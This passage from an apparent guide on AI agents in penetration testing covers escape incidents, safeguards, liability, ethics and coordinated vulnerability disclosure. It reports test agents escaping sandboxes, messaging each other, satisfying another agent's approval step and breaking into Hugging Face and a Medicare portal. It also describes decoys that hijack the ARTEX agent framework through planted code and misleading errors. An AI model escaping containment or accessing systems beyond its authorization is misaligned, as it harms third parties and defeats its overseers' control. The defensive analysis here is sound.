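OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about the message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, after an outage, the security team rebuilt the affected service and the tests resumed, although the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and began breaking into Hugging Face's systems within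 days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to discover its own part in it.

In June, an OpenAI agent also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay is serious even if little data leaked, because an owner who doesn't know about a break-in can't check what the intruder saw or warn anyone.

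Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic's agents reached outside organizations' systems three times during evaluations, and Happe and colleagues describe the agents as having escaped their test environments. Uren (2026) adds in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May and that Meta also disclosed an incident. There are too many cases to blame on one company's bad luck, but they don't show how often agents escape, because that also depends on how many tests ended without incident.

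Most ordinary users face a much smaller risk than these tests suggest. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. But the clinic's tester is closer to OpenAI's researchers than to a ChatGPT user, since she tells her agent to break into something and chose a model partly because it is less likely to refuse.

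### Precautions for an authorized test

She can do much of the work without touching the live site. The software company could lend her a copy filled with invented patients, which she would run on a network with no connection to anything else. An agent that misunderstands its task there can damage only the copy. The isolation must have no exceptions for convenience. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that the company had left available so they could install software. The tester should therefore put everything the agent needs on the network before disconnecting the network.

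The copy may differ from the clinic's real setup, so at some point the agent has to work on the live site. She then needs a list of permitted targets and a separate program that blocks connections to anything else. Telling the model to stay within the list is not enough, because it may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one it finds on a web page. Enforcing the list prevents the most common accident, in which the agent follows a link or uses a password it has found and ends up in someone else's system.

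For the booking site, however, a list of addresses is not precise enough, because the clinics share servers. If the company numbers all its letters in one series, a request for a letter by number could return one from any clinic. The agent could then read the medical records of a clinic that never agreed to the test, even with a listed address and a valid login. So the tester should permit requests only for letters that belong to patients she has invented.

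Logs don't prevent accidents, but they show what the agent touched, which often nobody can say afterwards. Happe and colleagues recommend that makers build logging into their tools. The harness itself should record each command and reply on a machine the agent can't write to, because a model's summary of what it did may omit or invent things. The tester has to read the log promptly and protect it, since it may contain the same private data she was trying not to expose.

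Human approval prevents a different kind of accident, in which an honest user's agent does something the user would have forbidden. But nobody can carefully review every action. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a night and the tester spends 15 seconds on each, the reviews will take more than eight hours, and she'll start approving actions without reading them long before the end. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI tend to go along with its judgment, even when it contradicts their own. If the harness requests approval only for risky actions, such as changing data, using a newly found password or connecting to a new system, she might get 40 requests and could spend two minutes on each.

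Approval also has to come through a channel the agents can't use. The agent at OpenAI that waited for a "GO" had a kind of approval step, but another agent was able to satisfy it.

Happe and colleagues classify human approval as a safety measure, not a security measure. It helps people who want to avoid harm, but a criminal who sees the question "Attack this server?" will click yes or delete the question from his copy of the software. An approval step therefore should not count as protection against misuse when someone decides whether a tool is safe to publish. It is still worth including for honest users.

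The last precaution is a stop procedure that specifies who may stop the agent, on what evidence, and who may restart it. This prevents failures like the one on June 27, when people saw a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue.

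Thirty minutes is too long for the clinic, because an agent that makes one request a second could collect 1,800 letters in that time. The tester loses almost nothing by pausing, so her harness should stop automatically at the first blocked connection or unfamiliar patient's name, and she should restart it only when she understands what happened. OpenAI's July restart shows why this matters. The security team had repaired the damage without knowing what the agents had been doing.

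### When the target attacks the tool

Testers also have to protect themselves from the systems they test. In late November 2026 two security companies showed that targets could take over ARTEX, the framework behind many of the year's criminal campaigns. They set up harmless decoys, pointed ARTEX at them and got it to run code the decoys supplied. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that one of the companies, NebuSec, succeeded in 33 of 36 runs on its first six decoys, once in only 27 seconds. The code ran in the same compartment as the user's passwords and keys, though neither company showed that the code could reach the rest of the computer.

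The 92% success rate applies to decoys that NebuSec designed for the purpose, so it doesn't predict how often a trap would work in practice. NebuSec also planted eight direct instructions, and the agent downloaded seven of them but obeyed none. It did run hostile code when the code was part of an ordinary-looking task. In the other company's single documented run, the agent first refused a suspicious step as unsafe, then carried it out after a series of misleading error messages. A model's caution therefore offers some protection against crude traps, but it can't be the main protection.

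A third team, Café Security Research, read ARTEX's code and found that it skips the approval step for every agent. ARTEX also checks scope only in its own records, not in the commands that agents run. A legitimate tester who believed the developer's statement that ARTEX was for authorized work would have lacked the two protections she most needed.

The flaw that lets victims strike back at criminals also endangers honest testers, who may hold passwords for several clients at once. If a thief has already broken into a clinic and left a trap there, an agent testing the clinic could give him the passwords for the tester's next client. The tester should run the agent in an isolated environment that contains only the temporary accounts the clinic made for this test, and destroy that environment afterward.

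### Whether hacking law covers an unplanned attack

If these controls fail and the agent copies records from a clinic outside the test's scope, the tester can't blame the agent, but federal prosecutors would still have to prove that she was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized. She was not aware of them if she was asleep at the time, but she is if she later reads the log and lets the agent continue.

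Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, applies similar reasoning to OpenAI. He told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such incidents under the current statute. He also doubted that amending it would clearly help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. No one at OpenAI directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

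Robert Morris argued that he had not meant his worm to do any damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended it to enter computers without authorization. Losing control of a program is no excuse for someone who meant it to break in. OpenAI meant its agents to attack test software, which it was entitled to do, and there is no public evidence that it meant them to enter Hugging Face. A thief who uses ARTEX to attack one shop and also hits its neighbor is in Morris's position, whereas the clinic's tester is in the same position as OpenAI because the attack the tester intended was authorized.

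Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. The comparison is apt because American law often holds a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. But that rule requires a guilty employee, and there isn't one here. Ohm's remark is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of a crime by OpenAI. Ohm himself said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

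Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks repeated incidents close part of the gap. The first company whose agent broke out could say it didn't know this was possible. After the third or fourth case, he believes no company can say that, and another incident would be at least "knowing".

He is right that companies can no longer use surprise as an excuse, but that alone is not enough for a prosecutor to prove a CFAA violation. A company may know that one of its agents could break out someday without knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular server now. The events at OpenAI offer more specific evidence of knowledge. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May and received an alert in June, and the complaint described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok. OpenAI's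 reply, in effect, is that the people who saw the early signs were not the ones who ran the July response. A court would have to decide whether knowledge scattered among several teams counts as the company's.

### Negligence, regulators and new bills

Kajunju's argument is more useful in a civil case. A negligence claim doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused the harm. Harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen usually counts.

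American judges sometimes test for negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is negligent if the cost of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose the tester needs two hours, worth $120, to set up a program that blocks connections outside the permitted list. If her agent has a 1% chance of straying without it, and that would cost another clinic $50,000, then P times L is $500. That is more than $120, so leaving the program out would be negligent. In practice nobody knows P very well, but the incidents of 2026 have made it hard to argue that it's close to zero.

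Uren considers those incidents foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. OpenAI's account gives his view a good deal of support. The company already had programs that read its models' working notes for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. But since OpenAI already used such programs elsewhere, the resources needed to run them on these tests must have been modest.

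Hugging Face is the obvious party to bring such a claim, but it hasn't joined the existing lawsuit. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. The nonprofit seeks only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to access computers without authorization, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

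The complaint relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording plainly covers a tester who runs an agent, and also one who adapts a model or harness. But the plaintiff still has to prove its case without relying on the loss of that defense. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's central charge under the state's hacking law, that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission". The nonprofit must therefore show that OpenAI acted knowingly, so the argument over what OpenAI knew arises again in civil court.

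The nonprofit must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case that a medical association brought against the insurer Aetna, which gives the claim some support. A court could still dismiss the case for lack of injury without addressing agents at all.

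Regulators can act without waiting for a victim. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Ohm named that power and state negligence law as existing ways to hold AI companies accountable. A company that promised secure testing and then left its monitors off would be easier to pursue than one that had promised nothing. State attorneys general can also act. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

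The proposal in Congress that most directly addresses this problem is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable measures to prevent it.

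Nearly every strong model can now hack, so a developer's liability under the bill would depend on what counts as reasonable measures. "Should have known" is a low standard for a crime, since a court could convict someone for something he failed to consider. The standard is easier to justify in a civil case, where the result is a payment. The clinic's tester might be both an operator and a developer if she wrote her own harness. Congress would help testers like her by stating that a permitted-target list, logs and a working stop procedure count as reasonable measures in an authorized test.

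Other bills address the problem indirectly. The AI Kill Switch Act would require top AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers a House bill that would have NIST write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. Such standards would help the clinic's staff tell the tester's agent from a thief's, although a thief would have no reason to follow them.

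Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. One argument for this is that a developer can control and inspect its own tests, while an outsider such as Hugging Face can't. Victims also wouldn't have to prove what a careful laboratory would have done. The main difficulty is that developers don't control everything their models do when other people use them. If the maker of an open-weight model had to pay for every break-in committed with it, developers would probably stop releasing such models, including the one the tester is using. The case for strict liability is much stronger for a developer's own tests, where the developer is also the user.

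Any of these rules will affect how honest companies are about their failures. Much of the complaint against OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own technical report. If candor mainly leads to lawsuits, the next company will publish less, so liability should come with a duty to report incidents. Kovacs reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open question, and it will remain one until a court or Congress acts.

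### Who is morally responsible

The law may leave a gap where ethics does not. Someone can be to blame for an accident that no prosecutor could charge.

Happe and colleagues begin with the user, in this case the tester. They compare her to an employer who delegates a task to a human agent and remains responsible for what he could foresee. The tester chose the target, gave the AI agent its goal and could have stopped it, so she can't pass all of the responsibility on to the maker of the harness or the model. They make an exception if the maker built the model for malicious purposes, or if the model or harness contains hidden malicious instructions, because the tester could not have known what she was running.

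An agent may seem partly responsible for what it does, particularly when it writes something like "This is arguably unauthorized" in its notes and then goes ahead. Happe and colleagues leave open whether an agent has the freedom and understanding that blame traditionally requires. The answer changes little for the people involved, just as a manager who leaves a reckless employee alone with patient records is at fault even though the employee is too.

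Responsibility becomes harder to assign when several people contribute. Suppose the agent copies four thousand letters from other clinics. The tester let it run overnight, and someone else wrote the harness and turned human approval off by default to make it faster. A company trained a capable model that seldom refuses, and the software company built a site that didn't check which patient was asking. None of these acts alone would have exposed a letter, and each party can blame the other three.

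The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed handling such cases through what he calls distributed moral responsibility. As Happe and colleagues summarize it, everyone who made a causal difference to the outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to lift the responsibility. Four people can each be fully responsible, just as two lifeguards who both ignore a drowning swimmer are each fully to blame.

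This removes the incentive to shift blame to the others and gives everyone in the chain a reason to prevent the harm. But taken literally it also covers the programmers who wrote the agent's web browser, so the exceptions matter more than the default. Happe and colleagues look for the ability to foresee the harm and the power to prevent it, both of which blame ordinarily requires. The tester had both, while the browser's programmers had neither in any useful sense. The author of the harness could foresee that some users would never change his default setting, and he could have chosen a different one. The model's maker could foresee misuse in general but had no control over this test, so it bears less blame for this accident than for releasing a dangerous model carelessly, if it did. The software company is to blame for the flaw, but hardly for what the agent did.

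A person may have a duty to put things right without being to blame. They may, for example, owe the other clinics an explanation, a corrected program or help with notifying patients. Floridi's default is much more plausible as a rule about who should help repair the damage than as a judgement of anyone's character.

Happe and colleagues then consider a tool that becomes dangerous after its release. Its maker adds the best safeguards available, including some that keep the agent within scope. Later, a user replaces the model with a stronger one, or the provider upgrades it. The tool's own code has not changed, but the new model gets around the safeguards in a way that nobody could reasonably have anticipated when the maker wrote them. Happe and colleagues conclude that the maker still contributed to the harm and may still have duties that come with his role, but that the case for blaming him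 is weak because it would mean judging his past work by knowledge that did not exist at the time.

The conclusion follows if nobody could have anticipated the change, but such changes are increasingly foreseeable in real tools. The research harness cochise, for example, became far more successful when newer models came out. An author who released a harness in 2023 could fairly say he was surprised. An author who releases one now can foresee that a future model might defeat his scope check, even if he can't foresee how. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents applies to him as much as to OpenAI.

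A harness's author should prepare for users to run it with models he hasn't tested. Happe and colleagues recommend that authors name the exact models they tested, evaluate at least two to separate the harness's contribution from the model's, and publish which actions the harness blocks and which it can't reliably prevent. The author could also make the harness stop and warn the user when it is run with an untested model. A criminal would delete the warning, but an honest tester would see that the safety results no longer apply and repeat the tests on an isolated copy.

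Whoever changes the model takes on much of the responsibility for what the agent then does. If the tester installs a stronger model halfway through her two weeks and goes straight back to the live site, she can't blame the author when safeguards he tested with a weaker model fail. If a provider upgrades a closed model without telling her, much of the responsibility falls on the provider, because it knows about the change and she doesn't. This can't happen with an open-weight model on her own machine, which changes only when she changes it.

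## Reporting the vulnerabilities an AI finds

After the first night on the live site, the tester sees in the log that her agent signed in as one invented patient and opened another's letter. Her contract requires her to tell her client, but it probably doesn't specify whom else she should tell or when. Those choices affect how long the several hundred other clinics using the software stay exposed.

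### From finding to publication

Most professionals practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of the faulty software first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline.

The tester first verifies the finding by repeating the agent's request by hand with her two invented patients, because agents often report flaws that don't exist. Checking a flaw can take much longer than finding it. When Claude found its first bug in Firefox, three researchers at Anthropic confirmed it, and by the time they had filed the report, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each item. Mozilla could sort through the findings itself, but a small software company probably can't, so the tester should send only what she has reproduced.

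Next she gets the clinic's consent to contact the company, since her contract may forbid her to discuss the results with anyone else. Her report to the company should be short and include the affected version and the steps to reproduce the flaw. If nobody answers, she can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The two sides then agree on a publication date, the company writes a fix and she tests it. Finally they publish a description, usually with a CVE number, so that the other clinics know they need the update. Her own client can switch off the letters page the same day, without waiting for any of this.

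The usual deadline is 90 days, which Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. That gives a maker time to write and test a fix, and a fixed number leaves less room for haggling. As Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains, the deadline also rested on the assumptions that people would write the fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime.

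### The case for publishing at once

Supporters of full disclosure think a researcher who finds a flaw should publish it immediately. Happe and colleagues describe a long debate in which practitioners wanted to publish flaws to force defenders to act, while vendors and coordination centers preferred to agree privately on a publication date.

The best argument for full disclosure is that it gives the software company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. The company pays for the fix, but patients suffer if there isn't one. While the flaw is secret, the company loses little by delaying, and clinics can't complain about a flaw they don't know exists. Disclosure also lets clinics protect themselves from any thief who already knows about it.

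However, this pressure would put patients at risk. On the day she published, several hundred clinics would have no fix to install, and anyone who read her post could exploit the flaw by changing the number of a letter. Some clinics would switch off the page, but many wouldn't see the post in time.

A deadline keeps much of the pressure on software makers while giving them time to fix the flaw first, but it only works if they believe the researcher will publish. Google published flaws in Apple and Microsoft software after both companies missed its 90-day deadline. The disclosures were controversial, and MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that Google then added a 14-day grace period for makers that had already scheduled a fix.

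Anthropic has enforced its deadlines less strictly. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still unpublished, with another 168 due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious findings were overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have protected users, but maintainers who expect an extension have less reason to meet the original deadline.

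### Too many reports at curl

Coordinated disclosure relies on the recipient being able to read the report. The free program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A small group of maintainers handles its security reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures about these reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

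In 2024, about 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. The share for 2025 was about 5% by early July, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). A maintainer therefore had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven. If three people each spend an hour on every report, the work needed to find a real flaw rose from about 20 hours to 60.

Stenberg classified about 20% of the 2025 reports as AI slop, meaning worthless text that a model had clearly written. Removing those reports would have raised the valid share only from 5% to about 6%, so obvious slop was not the main cause of the decline. He suspected that AI had also produced many of the other bad reports, but he couldn't prove it.

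Curl's bounty program had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws since 2019, but the money also attracted people who hadn't checked their claims. According to LWN, Stenberg required reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project then ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

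The reports then improved. In April Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the share of real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, although almost every reporter now used AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models probably mattered more, since maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same change. Bounties still seem to attract invalid reports. According to a headline in IT Pro, Google paused its own open-source bounty because of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

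The better reports gave the maintainers more work. They received about two reports a week in 2025 and more than one a day by spring 2026. At three hours per report, that is an increase from about 6 hours a week to more than 21. They also had to fix the vulnerabilities they confirmed. By November 2026 they had confirmed 81 that year, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

In July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting reports for a month. Stenberg said it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had feared a flood of reports when the form reopened on August 3, but only seven came in the first week. Nobody knows yet whether attackers took advantage of the pause.

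On October 26 curl went further and began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. This is close to full disclosure, but the maintainers chose it, and they did so to share the work. Outsiders can now help judge a report, write the fix and look for similar mistakes nearby. Stenberg concedes that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws before users have an update. That seems a reasonable risk to take with minor flaws when a project's maintainers can't keep up. Curl's *vulnerability disclosure policy* still keeps serious flaws private until a release with the fix is ready.

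### What counts as a valid finding

A project can find a report a nuisance even when the company that sent it considers it valid. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers, who had asked for the scan, confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, according to Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Three were not bugs, and another was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91% of the findings were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that the project had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

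Anthropic reports that by November 2, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as valid. The valid findings include bugs that a maintainer may never fix because an attacker can't reach the faulty code.

By the same date Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share should rise. But finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, and a shorter deadline wouldn't give projects more maintainers. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic therefore promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings.

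### From a fix to a working attack

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a published fix, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Finding the flaw this way used to take an expert days or weeks, and researchers held back technical details after a fix came out so that users could install it first.

Montalbano, in *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours*, reports a Cogent Research study of 69,159 known vulnerabilities. In the study, the time attackers needed to develop an exploit fell from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day in April 2026, a factor of about 250. The exact factor deserves little weight because, if the older figure is an average, a few flaws that went unexploited for years could have raised it a great deal.

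A study by Anthropic supports the later figure better than the earlier one. It found that models could turn patches into working exploits within hours, according to The Decoder. An attacker must still find vulnerable machines, deliver the code and avoid detection, so a working exploit doesn't mean an immediate break-in, but defenders can no longer count on having weeks to install a patch.

Even a careful release process now leaves time for an attack. Curl adds the fix for a serious flaw to its public code up to 48 hours before the release that users can install. If an exploit takes 12 hours to write, attackers could have a day and a half to use it before an official update exists.

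A fix may take years to reach everyone after its release. In 2026 an American power infrastructure company asked the curl maintainers to update an old copy of their library on a Windows machine. The maintainers couldn't, because another program had installed it and only that program's maker could safely replace it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes a similar delay before a fix in a shared component reaches the products built on it.

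### Shorter deadlines or delayed details

Silvanovich (2026) announced Google's new rules in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13, 2026, and Anthropic published its own revised policy three days later.

| Policy | Deadline if there is no fix | Technical details after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Google, now | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Google, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | Day 60 |
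| Google, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, reports made from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high or critical flaws, 45 for others | 30 days after the fix |
| OpenAI, policy of June 2025 | Open-ended | Open-ended |

The speed with which attackers turn fixes into exploits is a reason to doubt the value of delaying details, but not a reason for shorter deadlines, because attackers can't study a fix that doesn't exist yet. The case for shorter deadlines depends on the chance of rediscovery, meaning that somebody else finds the same flaw. Suppose that chance is one in a thousand each day. Over 90 days it is about 9%. If better models raise the daily chance to one in a hundred, it becomes about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30.

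Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Curl's experience supports the claim, since Stenberg has received detailed reports of the same flaw from different people. There is therefore a good case for deadlines shorter than 90 days, but the best number of days is mostly a guess.

A shorter deadline also helps only if the maker can meet it. If the booking company needs 60 days and the tester publishes on day 30, thieves can know about the flaw for a month before the clinics have a fix. A report sent on the first day of curl's break in July would have reached a 30-day deadline before the maintainers reopened their form. Makers told Google that a sudden change would expose users in this way. They also feared that flaws with a public deadline would take priority over more serious ones, and that some makers would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Google's gradual schedule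 sensibly addresses the first worry but only partly addresses the others.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open by default because AI would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. This gives maintainers more time, but it removes the pressure of a deadline.

The two companies with deadlines disagree about whether a deadline should depend on a flaw's severity. Google applies one deadline to everything it reports, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is true, but attackers can do more damage with a severe flaw, so a maker with too few staff should fix the worst flaws first. A single deadline suits Google better than it would suit most others who report flaws, because its Project Zero team reports only flaws with substantial impact.

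They also disagree about how long to withhold a flaw's details after it is fixed. Silvanovich considers the old 30-day delay meaningless when attackers can read the fix. Anthropic shortened its delay but kept one. Google's new rule still leaves a delay when a maker fixes a flaw quickly. If the fix comes on day 10, Google publishes the details 80 days later, compared with 30 under the old rule, but if it comes on day 85, Google waits only five days.

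For most flaws, the best compromise is to publish a plain description with the fix and hold back the working exploit for a few weeks. Defenders need the description to judge how urgent the update is, while the exploit mainly helps attackers who couldn't write their own. Holding back the exploit makes little difference with the letter flaw, because the description is enough to carry out the attack. So the tester should ask the company to update as many clinics as it can before she publishes anything, and offer it 30 days, with an extension if it is making progress.

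She would allow much less time if the logs showed somebody was already stealing letters. Google and Anthropic aim for seven days in such cases, because secrecy no longer protects victims from an attacker who already knows the flaw.

### Duties to tell the state

The company may also have to tell a government. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting to a national response team and to ENISA. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

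The tester's own discovery doesn't trigger this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. She isn't malicious, and she has permission. But if she emails the company logs showing that a stranger downloaded four thousand letters, its 24-hour deadline could start then, provided the Act covers its software.

In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the proposed duty. They warned that government agencies would hold a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or the agencies could use for surveillance. They also feared that early reporting would disrupt work on the fix. The final law lets authorities delay passing on a report for good security reasons, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws gives better protection, because it keeps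 most AI findings off the list, and at least one attacker already knows about each flaw on it.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The same rules bar researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A tester in Shanghai could therefore report the letter flaw to an American booking company, but not to CERT/CC.

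The Chinese government presents the rule as a way to get flaws fixed. Critics mainly object that it also supplies flaws to the state's hackers. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to China's civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days. This evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders can't trace a particular attack to a particular report. But a state that receives thousands of unfixed flaws and also runs hacking operations has an obvious temptation to exploit them, and AI will increase the number it receives.

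The ministry has shown that it expects early notice of vulnerabilities. In late 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months after an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package. The company had told Log4j's maintainers first, as coordinated disclosure calls for, but had not promptly told the ministry.

### An attack with no users to protect

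Some discoveries don't need a disclosure deadline. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

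The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. According to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published.

Nobody had deployed the HAWK signature method, so publishing the attack exposed no users, and there was no update to wait for. Immediate publication also warned anyone planning to build on HAWK. The choice would have been much harder if banks had already been signing payments with it. Replacing a signature method means changing a standard and then every program and device that follows it, which can take years. Anthropic's new policy allows for such flaws by letting the company agree on a longer timeline. NIST reduces the risk of needing a longer timeline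 by inviting the public to attack its candidates for years before it chooses a standard.

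## Writing and judging the ethics section of a paper

Once the other clinics have installed the fix, the tester writes a paper about the harness that found the letter flaw. Security researchers publish mainly at conferences, and six of the leading ones reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. She dealt with the flaw by reporting it, but the harness is a bigger problem because anyone who obtains or rebuilds it can use it on a clinic that never agreed to a test. Her paper has to explain what she has done about this risk.

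### The Menlo Report's four principles

Four of the six conferences refer authors, directly or indirectly, to *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to ethics in research on computers and networks. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the report, which takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American guide for medical and behavioral research, and adds a fourth. It also looks beyond the people who take part in a study, whom medical ethics mostly protects, because an experiment on a computer can hurt people the researcher never meets.

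Respect for persons means that people join research voluntarily, knowing the risks, and that those who can't decide for themselves are protected. It also covers people the research affects but doesn't study, such as a clinic's patients, who don't agree to take part in research by booking an appointment. If the risk is minimal, an organization with a direct relationship to its users can sometimes consent for them, so the clinic might be able to consent for its own patients, but not for another clinic's. The tester avoided most of this problem by inventing patients, but nobody can consent for the people a stranger later attacks with her harness.

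Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing probable benefits and minimizing probable harms. *The Menlo Report* includes malicious actors among the groups to consider, because the harm they could do with published results might outweigh the good the researcher intended. Only benefits to society count against the risks, so the benefit to the researcher's career doesn't. The principle doesn't require her to remove every risk, which would end useful research, but she should prepare for accidents, for example with a list of people to notify.

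Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. A large company can run a newly published agent on its own systems the next day and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. A clinic with a dozen staff probably can't do this, which leaves it exposed to criminals using the same agent.

Under the principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. In an agent paper, openness conflicts with beneficence because the prompts that let reviewers check the work would also let a criminal repeat it. Under the Menlo approach, researchers limit what they disclose, and to whom, based on the harm they expect, but they still have to work out where the limit lies.

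This vagueness is a common complaint. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analyzed 99 calls for papers from four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, some of whom found the Menlo guidance hard to act on. The conferences only began mentioning the guidance in 2022, ten years after it came out.

### What the conferences ask for

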